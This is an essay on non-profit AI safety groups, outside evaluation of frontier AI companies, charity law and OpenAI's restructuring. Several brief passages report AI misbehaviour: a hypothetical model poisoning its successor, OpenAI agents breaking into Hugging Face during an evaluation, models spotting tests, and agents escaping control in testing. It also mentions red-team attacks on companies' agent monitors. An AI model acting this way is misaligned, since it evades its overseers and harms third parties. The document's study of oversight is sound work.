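# Non-profit AI safety organisations and public transparency

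## The organisations and the argument for them

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers and users intend. Much of this work on the most capable general-purpose models happens inside the frontier AI companies that build them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A number of non-profits, which may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners, work outside these companies. Some do their own alignment research. Others test the companies' models, review their safety practices, publicly grade the companies or campaign for rules. Supporters of these groups argue that AI becomes safer, and the public has good reason for trust, when outsiders examine the companies for the public good and publish what they find.

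### Why testing the product is not enough

Anyone can try to make a chatbot misbehave, and people find real faults this way, but it is hard to tell from a finished product whether its developer has the risks under control.

Companies use their models before they sell them, and never sell some of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, points out that a developer may run a dangerous system only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research is a third-party evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer that tests AI systems or reviews safety practices. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that poisons its successor inside the company, long before any release. Apollo also argues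 that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models during an evaluation, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and what staff do when they see something worrying, and testers cannot discover these by prompting the model.

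Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators struggling with this problem.

Companies do publish their own test results, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Brundage and colleagues object that such material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The company also has a financial interest in the result. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The companies accept part of this criticism. OpenAI's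 *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, lists protection against blind spots among the reasons for using outside testers.

### Five kinds of organisation

Alignment research groups work on the technical problem itself. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Redwood Research works largely on what it calls AI control, methods that keep a model from doing serious harm even if its goals turn out to be wrong. FAR.AI, which incorporated in October 2022, does research and sells advice to companies that build frontier models. It says on its page *We are committed to transparency* that it charges fees to avoid subsidising private firms.

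Evaluators measure what models can do and how they behave. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Transluce builds AI tools for analysing other AI systems and releases them openly. Its founders argue in their letter, *Introducing Transluce*, that public oversight is meaningful only if outsiders can check the auditing tools too.

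The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for auditing but does not perform audits. An audit checks a company's claims against a standard, using non-public information, and ends in a stated conclusion. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before co-founding AVERI, told Kahn (2026) that it is a think tank (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's aim is to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

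The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives each leading developer a letter grade, based mostly on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The Center for AI Safety does some research but is best known for advocacy, especially its one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

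The organisations' roles overlap. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own agents, in which they found a number of new vulnerabilities. This work was evaluation, regardless of Redwood's main business.

A more important difference is how much each kind of work depends on the companies. An organisation can publish a rating or run a campaign without anyone's permission, but it usually needs the developer's permission to evaluate a model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run.

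### From MIRI to METR

By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to it. Between 2013 and 2018 it worked on the problem's mathematical foundations, but by 2020 its leaders doubted that this research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI, the oldest alignment research group, is now mainly an advocacy organisation. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into addressing the public and policymakers, and it argues that AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

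Evaluation began separately, inside the companies. TIME reported that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing tests of AI. Her project developed within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), as ARC Evals, and became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023. In March 2023 it had reported on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

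*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement METR had published by May 2024, corrected people who had concluded that METR was the companies' auditor. METR wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited either model. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations and gave three reasons for not calling them audits. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one had formally agreed that the findings would bear on the decision to release. And METR had too little access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI conceded in its GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that went on sale, which had improved in some of the areas that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would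 have to test that final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities.

Arrangements have since become more formal. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits, though at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

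### The argument as a chain of claims

The case for these organisations, and for evaluators above all, runs through five claims:

1. A public purpose and independent money give an organisation reason to be candid.
2. Access to a company's models, records and staff lets the organisation find problems.
3. Publication exposes those problems to everyone.
4. Exposure changes what companies do.
5. The record of all this warrants the public's trust.

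Each claim depends on the one before it. METR's tests of GPT-4 illustrate what happens when one of them doesn't hold. METR had a public purpose and took no payment from OpenAI, but it had inadequate access and no right to publish on its own authority, so a clean result would have given little reason to trust the model.

An organisation's candour depends on its incentives. Charity law can tie it to a public purpose, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a large supply of free tokens, the units in which companies meter and sell the use of their models. These are reasons to expect candour, but they do not guarantee it. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill for access. Even an evaluator that takes no funding from the companies therefore has a motive to stay on good terms with them if it wants access again.

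The claim about access has the most direct support. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes for AI safety found problems that developers fixed before release. The tests are good evidence that access helps testers find faults, but both testers were public bodies, so the results don't support the case for non-profits in particular. The exercise at OpenAI is more relevant to that case, as is a similar one in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

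Exposure could change a company's conduct if customers, insurers or legislators read about a fault and press for a repair. In September 2026, METR's president told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The prospect of a review may also lead a company to invest in safeguards earlier, though Brundage and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. A company may also fix a fault that an evaluator reports to it privately, in which case publication plays no part.

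The chain of argument is meant to establish trustworthiness, meaning that the public's trust would be justified. OpenAI says it hopes that outside testing will foster trust, but any company would like people to trust it whether or not its models are safe. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, was referring to justified trust when she warned in the Axios report that "we have not put the governance in place to deserve the trust".

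Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, several of which would presumably do some of the auditing they recommend. The argument may still be sound, but each step needs evidence beyond its advocates' confidence.

### Four dissents

Some critics hold that the industry has captured its evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, citing its social ties with company staff, the free tokens it receives and its size of about 35 people. Others worry that publishing details of a dangerous capability, or of a way round a safeguard, helps attackers as well as scientists. According to UK AISI's summary, even the Canadian AI Safety Institute's case for maximum transparency makes an exception for such details. A third group thinks government should do the work, because companies cannot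 opt out of legally required oversight, whereas Anthropic can stop working with METR (Gyges, 2026). A fourth thinks commercial auditors would do it better, because they have the staff, the procedures and experience from other industries.

The commercial case has little support so far. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for instance, how often a model writes software with security holes. But he was criticising evaluations in general, and Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients.

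Brundage and colleagues argue against government auditing because most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and to match the speed of the industry, and because a single overseer would concentrate too much power. They would have private bodies carry out the audits while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, roughly as in financial auditing. This division of labour is reasonable, but it gives no particular reason to choose non-profits, and Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting and testing firms could do the work. Defenders of the non-profit form have to show that a public purpose and donated money make an auditor more candid than one that earns fees.

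### External scrutiny and public transparency

External scrutiny is examination by people the company does not control, whether or not anyone publishes the results. Public transparency is the release of information to everyone. Either can occur without the other. METR's early work, done under non-disclosure agreements, was external scrutiny that made little information public. When a company writes a system card alone, it releases information to the public without outside examination.

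People who favour both publication and outside scrutiny disagree about which matters more. Brundage and colleagues favour scrutiny. They argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more will not by itself produce well-founded trust. Their model is the financial auditor, who reads a company's private accounts and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

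In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that AI safety is ready for this. Cotra argues that companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore calls for "evidence transparency", meaning that investigators should behave like scientists and publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions.

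Cotra expects several benefits. Rival companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they now do mainly through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain far less from speed, so they would probably weigh risk against speed differently. Readers could also judge the evaluators, since a verdict alone would not show whether an investigation was thorough or lenient.

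Cotra concedes that evidence transparency has limits. Companies redact trade secrets, and evaluators run short of time. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code behind the analysis. Outside scientists must still trust that the evaluator is not lying.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a shared standard exists. A financial auditor's short opinion is informative because accounting rules define what it means. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI audits need meaningful standards of their own. Until those exist, a verdict alone conveys mainly the evaluator's judgement. This favours Cotra's position for now, at least where publication would not itself do harm.

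The case for outside scrutiny and the case for publication also need different evidence. If a company fixes a flaw after a confidential report, that is evidence for scrutiny but doesn't test the value of publication. Readers of a published risk report that no outsider has checked may learn a good deal about the company's methods but have little way to tell whether the conclusions are right.

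## What charitable status requires and what it leaves open

Economists call the ban on paying out a non-profit's surplus the non-distribution constraint. Much of the case for expecting candour from a non-profit evaluator depends on this constraint, but it still allows an organisation to charge high fees or pay good salaries.

### Why a ban on taking profits might keep a supplier honest

The standard account of the non-profit form comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who published *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* in 1980. Some services are hard to judge even after the buyer has paid. Someone who pays for a parent's care in a distant nursing home sees little of that care, and someone who gives money for famine relief never sees the grain arrive. An owner who keeps the profits can gain by lowering quality, and buyers who know this may refuse to pay for good quality. Hansmann called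 this problem "contract failure". If the people in charge can't keep the savings, they have less reason to lower quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) says this theory has explained the non-profit form for five decades, and gives colleges as an example.

AI evaluation seems to fit the theory well. Few readers of a report on an unreleased model could repeat the tests, and hardly anyone outside would know if the evaluator skipped the tedious ones.

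In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into a short mathematical model. A founder chooses a legal form, sells one unit of a service at a price P, and then decides how good the service will be. No court can verify the quality, so a disappointed buyer cannot sue. Let Q be the quality promised and q the quality delivered. For each unit by which q falls short of Q, the founder suffers a non-monetary loss of b, through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. Suppose also that quality q costs q²/2 to produce, a convenient special case of the model's general cost function.

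A for-profit founder keeps the surplus as income, and so maximises

P − q²/2 − b(Q − q).

A little more quality costs q and saves b, so the founder stops at q = b.

A non-profit founder can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, and values each dollar of it at d, which is less than 1. This founder maximises

d(P − q²/2) − b(Q − q)

and stops at q = b/d. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, the for-profit delivers quality of 1 and the non-profit delivers 2, provided the founder promised at least that much. Both founders have the same conscience. Cheating just pays the non-profit founder half as well.

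A selfish founder might still choose the non-profit form, because buyers expect a for-profit to cut quality and will pay it less. Let z be the price buyers would pay for a promise kept in full, and m the amount they deduct for each unit of quality they expect to be missing. If the promise is Q = 2, the non-profit founder collects z, spends 2 on quality and values the remainder at half, for a total of (z − 2)/2. The for-profit founder delivers one unit less, so he collects z − m, spends 0.5 on quality and loses a further 1 for the shortfall, for a total of z − m − 1.5. When z is 4, the non-profit form is better for the founder if m is above 1.5. When z is 10, m has to be above 4.5. The more money there is to be made, the more buyers must care about hidden quality before a founder will give up the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit.

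They add a condition that matters a great deal for AI, which is that the commitment is worth something only if the founder cannot collect money as a non-profit, convert to a for-profit and then pocket it. In 2001 they thought American law made the commitment "pretty credible", though they noted some abuses.

In the model, donations also raise quality at a non-profit. Each additional perquisite is worth less than the last, so a gift reduces the temptation to save money through shoddy work. The same gift to a for-profit leaves its quality at q = b. This is encouraging for METR, which is funded mostly by donations. Glaeser and Shleifer mention a certifier in a similar position, the Gemological Institute of America, which grades diamonds. It is a non-profit, presumably in part so that buyers won't suspect sellers of corrupting it.

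One objection to this argument is that *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a Michigan Law Review article, holds that contract failure explains why donors want non-profits but confuses the analysis of organisations that serve customers. An AI evaluator's position is more unusual still, because donors fund the work, a company supplies the model and the public reads the report. The non-distribution constraint assures donors that nobody will take their money as profit, but it assures the public only to the extent that donors want what the public wants.

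A more damaging objection comes from *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), which argues that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, because managers like leisure as well as income and poor work takes less effort. In the model, if quality takes the founder's effort instead of money, the non-profit founder bears the full burden of that effort. The founder then maximises dP − q²/2 − b(Q − q) and chooses q = b, as the for-profit founder does, so the non-profit's advantage disappears. Evaluation requires money for computing time and extra staff, but reading a thousand transcripts carefully is mostly effort, and the legal form may not help much there. The article also argues that the form can't work as a signal, because a lazy provider gives up even less by adopting it.

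A related worry is who runs a non-profit when it has no owners. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found that hospitals, museums, universities and churches all showed significant signs of capture by their elite workers. These institutions still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. Organisations that evaluate frontier models face less competitive pressure because few others can do the work.

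### Evidence from nursing homes

If Hansmann was right, non-profits should provide better quality where quality is hard to see. Researchers have studied this most in nursing homes. In 2009 Comondore and colleagues pooled the results of 82 studies comparing non-profit with for-profit homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives their estimates:

| Outcome | Non-profit relative to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
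|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Deficiencies found by inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. All four estimates favour the non-profits, but the intervals for restraints and deficiencies include 1, so chance could explain those two. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant measure favoured non-profit homes, and in 3, every one favoured for-profit homes. The other 39 fitted neither pattern. Comondore and colleagues estimated that if non-profits provided all the care, residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers in the United States and 600 fewer in Canada.

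That estimate assumes that ownership causes the difference, which these studies cannot establish because nursing homes are not assigned to owners at random. Non-profit homes may have healthier residents, richer local donors or more money per bed. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, examined statutory quality audits of all 10,168 German homes and found that for-profits had lower quality in five of six categories and charged about 10% less. The model predicts this price gap, since buyers pay more where they expect better care, but it is also possible that the extra money produces the higher quality and legal form has no effect.

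*Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* reported no statistically significant difference between non-profit and for-profit homes in Sweden, either in resources such as staffing or in how they delivered care. Glaeser and Shleifer's response to such results is that quality a court can't verify is also hard for a researcher to measure, so the data may miss a real non-profit advantage. They may be right, but the same argument could be used to explain almost any null result.

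So the evidence supports a modest advantage in some places, of around a tenth on the measures above, which is far smaller than the doubling in the worked example. It comes from an industry with regular inspections and thousands of homes to compare, and there is no similar body of evidence on AI evaluators.

### What American law requires

Most American charities hold their status under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, they must pursue purposes listed in the statute, which include scientific research, education and "testing for public safety".

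Donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation whose only exempt purpose is safety testing, so an AI evaluator that needs donations does better to qualify as scientific or educational. But Treasury regulations do not count the ordinary product testing that accompanies commercial operations as scientific research. In 1968 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled that an organisation engaged mainly in testing drugs for pharmaceutical companies did not qualify, because the work served the manufacturers. A group that only ran confidential pre-release tests for AI developers would risk the same outcome. Publishing the results would help, because making them available to everyone on equal terms is one way to show that research serves the public interest.

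The tax code imposes the non-distribution constraint by barring charities from letting net earnings benefit insiders. A charity may still pay reasonable salaries. If it overpays a director or executive, that person owes a tax of 25% of the excess, rising to 200% if they don't return the excess in time. A wider rule on private benefit also covers outsiders, so a charity's work may help a private firm only incidentally. FAR.AI's policy of charging frontier companies for advice fits this rule.

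Lobbying may not form a substantial part of a charity's activities. Charities that want a clearer limit can choose a formula instead, which lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable expenditure on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Charities may not support or oppose candidates for office. A group such as MIRI may still tell the public that AI development should halt, as long as it keeps its lobbying for particular bills within the limits. The Center for AI Safety set up a separate Action Fund under a section of the tax code that permits unlimited lobbying but does not let donors deduct their gifts.

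State law also requires directors to take reasonable care, put the charity's interests before their own and stick to its stated purposes. A company's shareholders can sue directors or vote them out, but a charity usually has nobody with those powers. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who has many other responsibilities.

Most charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the IRS and must show it to anyone who asks. The form covers how much the charity raised and spent, what it paid its senior people, who sits on the board and whether it did business with insiders. FAR.AI posts its returns for 2022 to 2024 on its website, together with its original application for tax exemption.

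A charity's annual return to the IRS leaves large gaps for the public. It includes the names of the main donors, but a typical charity's public copy omits them. With extensions, a return can appear more than ten months after the end of the year it covers. The instructions tell charities to leave donated services out of their revenue, so an evaluator's free use of a company's models may not show up. A reader also wouldn't learn which models the evaluator tested, what access it had or what a company made it remove from a report.

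### The British public-benefit test

In England and Wales, every purpose of a charity must fall under one of the headings in the Charities Act 2011 and be for the public benefit. To be for the public benefit, a purpose must do identifiable good, any harm it causes must not outweigh that good, and the good must reach the public or a sufficient section of it. Any private benefit must be incidental. The law does not presume that any purpose is for the public benefit.

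In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1981), a judge refused charitable status to a trust that Amnesty International had set up. The judge held that research can be charitable if its subject is useful and the researchers intend to share what they learn. A British institute that proposed to study AI models and share its findings only with their developers would therefore have trouble registering as a research charity. The judge also held that changing the law or government policy is a political purpose, not a charitable one. A charity can campaign for new legislation in support of its other work, but a group that existed to get advanced AI banned by law would probably not qualify.

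Trustees are usually unpaid. They must explain each year how the charity's work has benefited the public. All but small charities file accounts that anyone can read on the regulator's website, though charities don't have to name ordinary donors in them.

British law therefore comes closer than American law to making publication a condition of charitable research, but neither country requires a charity to publish any particular finding. Charity law did not prevent the non-disclosure agreements that covered METR's first tests. An evaluator can also run its tests badly and still comply with every rule described above.

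### The forms that safety groups have chosen

Among the evaluators, METR is a non-profit, and Transluce is an independent 501(c)(3), according to its *Governance* page. Young groups often operate under another charity's status before they have their own. *We are committed to transparency* explains that for most of 2022 FAR.AI was a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, which held its tax exemption and filed its accounts. Apollo Research began in 2023 under a similar arrangement with the charity Rethink Priorities. The charity's status covers a project only while the arrangement lasts. Founders who leave can set up their own charity or a company with shareholders, so a donor can't tell from a group's origins who may take its profits today.

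Goodfire, which develops methods for interpreting the internal workings of AI models, is a for-profit company that raised money from venture capital firms. Its work may be as good as any charity's, but its investors expect a return.

A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company. Its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, but it can pay out any amount of its profit, so the non-distribution constraint does not apply. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, d is 1, and only conscience and reputation keep quality up. The duty to weigh the public purpose is also hard to enforce. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a sufficiently large stake can sue over it, and the company has to report on its public benefit only to shareholders and only every two years. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. So is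 OpenAI's business, although a charity controls it.

### OpenAI's charity and its company

OpenAI has tested the limits of charitable status more than any other AI organisation. It began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, capped investors' returns and left the charity's board in control.

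OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, so the board could not enforce its decision without losing the organisation it was meant to govern. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

A year later OpenAI planned to take away the power as well. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, its December 2024 proposal would have turned the business into a typical public benefit corporation and the charity into a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. This is roughly what one would expect from the model, since the profits at stake had become enormous and the non-profit form was getting in the way of raising money.

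OpenAI's recapitalization faced investigations by two state attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in California as its attorney general, ran a parallel investigation. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. By then it had agreed, at the prompting of both attorneys general, to leave the charity in control.

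The deal closed in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. Jennings and Bonta chose not to object, on conditions that OpenAI set out in a memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) and in similar commitments to Delaware. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

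The safety conditions go well beyond an ordinary public benefit corporation's duties. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise the opposition, describing the mission-only rule and the committee's powers as "silver linings".

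The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The Foundation keeps control as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. The weak point is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the rights of those shares. This gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but not the power to veto the change.

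### What the charity received

After the deal, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, then worth some $130 billion on paper, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to further shares. According to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, the warrant takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment, part of it for curing diseases.

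Whether that was a fair price depends on what the charity gave up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a transaction at fair market value would have left the charity with more than half the shares. California consented on the assumption that the terms were fair or reasonable to the charity, and Delaware had Moelis's advice, but control of a company that might build artificial general intelligence is hard to value. Glaeser and Shleifer's condition was that nobody should be able to convert a non-profit and pocket the gains. OpenAI met this condition in part, since the charity kept a very large asset but investors acquired a claim to unlimited profits that the old structure had denied them.

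The Foundation's wealth is also tied to the company it oversees. Delaying a profitable model would reduce the value of its endowment and of the grants it hopes to make. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asking whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

### The first year under the new rules

The Foundation's directors are supposed to restrain the company, but a year after the deal, nine of the eleven also sat on its board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second separate director, which gave OpenAI exactly the two it was required to have. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on where their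 duties lie, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, though its outcome rather supports Weissman's point.

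The *Report Card* also criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement. The new wording appeared in the charity's Form 990, where earlier returns had referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Public filing helped in a small way here, because outsiders noticed the change. But the conditions protect only the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI can describe itself more loosely elsewhere.

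Not For Private Gain (2026) called the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 the most significant test yet of the new arrangements. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of little use against models still under evaluation. But its remit also covers safety practices during development, and those practices failed. The committee may have demanded improvements in private, but the public has had little way to judge whether it did enough.

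A private lawsuit revealed facts that the official arrangements had not. Donors can rarely enforce a charity's purposes in an American court, but Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Altman, and the case reached trial in 2026. According to the *Report Card*, documents from the case showed that OpenAI had dealings with companies in which its leaders had personal stakes. One was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. The lawsuit did not undo the restructuring, and the Foundation and the company were both still in place in November 2026.

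Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the deal. California sued. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company and refers to the two together as "OpenAI". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The last allegation is striking because OpenAI had promised the department regular meetings and timely information.

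Bonta had spent a year and a half securing promises under charity law when something went badly wrong and California sued. Although those promises were in place, the statutes in the complaint's caption concern unfair competition and public nuisance. The state could have brought similar claims against a company with no charity above it.

OpenAI's case suggests that a charitable purpose constrains property and formal powers more firmly than conduct. Without the charity, the attorneys general would have had no comparable grounds for intervening in 2024, and the original plan would probably have gone through. Their intervention let the Foundation keep a great deal of money and some real powers. Whether those powers are used depends on directors, most of whom have a second loyalty, and the pressure on them is growing. In June 2026, the company confidentially filed papers for a possible public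 share sale (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Small non-profit evaluators have no large assets to divide, so their founders would gain less from a conversion, but an attorney general is also much less likely to spend a year examining a conversion of that size. If companies come to pay large sums for AI audits, these founders will face a milder version of the choice that OpenAI faced, probably with less outside scrutiny.

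## Who pays, and how conflicts of interest are handled

The non-distribution constraint stops a non-profit's managers from keeping its surplus, but it doesn't restrict who funds the organisation. A charity could be funded entirely by donations from shareholders in the companies it evaluates and still comply. It would then have a conflict of interest, which is a financial, employment or personal tie that could bias its judgement or appear to do so.

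Some of the best measurements of how funding can affect research conclusions come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the product. The sponsored studies did not generally do worse on standard checks of method, so those checks would not have revealed the difference.

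### Where the money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant, of about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which collect money from many people and choose who receives it. Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed too, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

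Several of the field's largest private donors have also invested in Anthropic. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. Schmidt Sciences is Schmidt's foundation. Jane Street has also bought Anthropic shares.

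Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy and for years the largest funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, went to work at Anthropic in 2025.

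Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the ties of the forum's members and repeatedly found the same pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to start evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar complaint about groups that warn of harm from AI.

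The ties make bias possible but don't show its direction. One of Bak-Coleman's main examples is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI, a university research centre and Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the forum. Yet Hedley has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, which is hardly what one would expect of a captured evaluator. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection and argues that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. That is hard to dispute when the question is how independent the evaluators look, because outsiders can see the ties but not the intentions.

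### Three policies on company money

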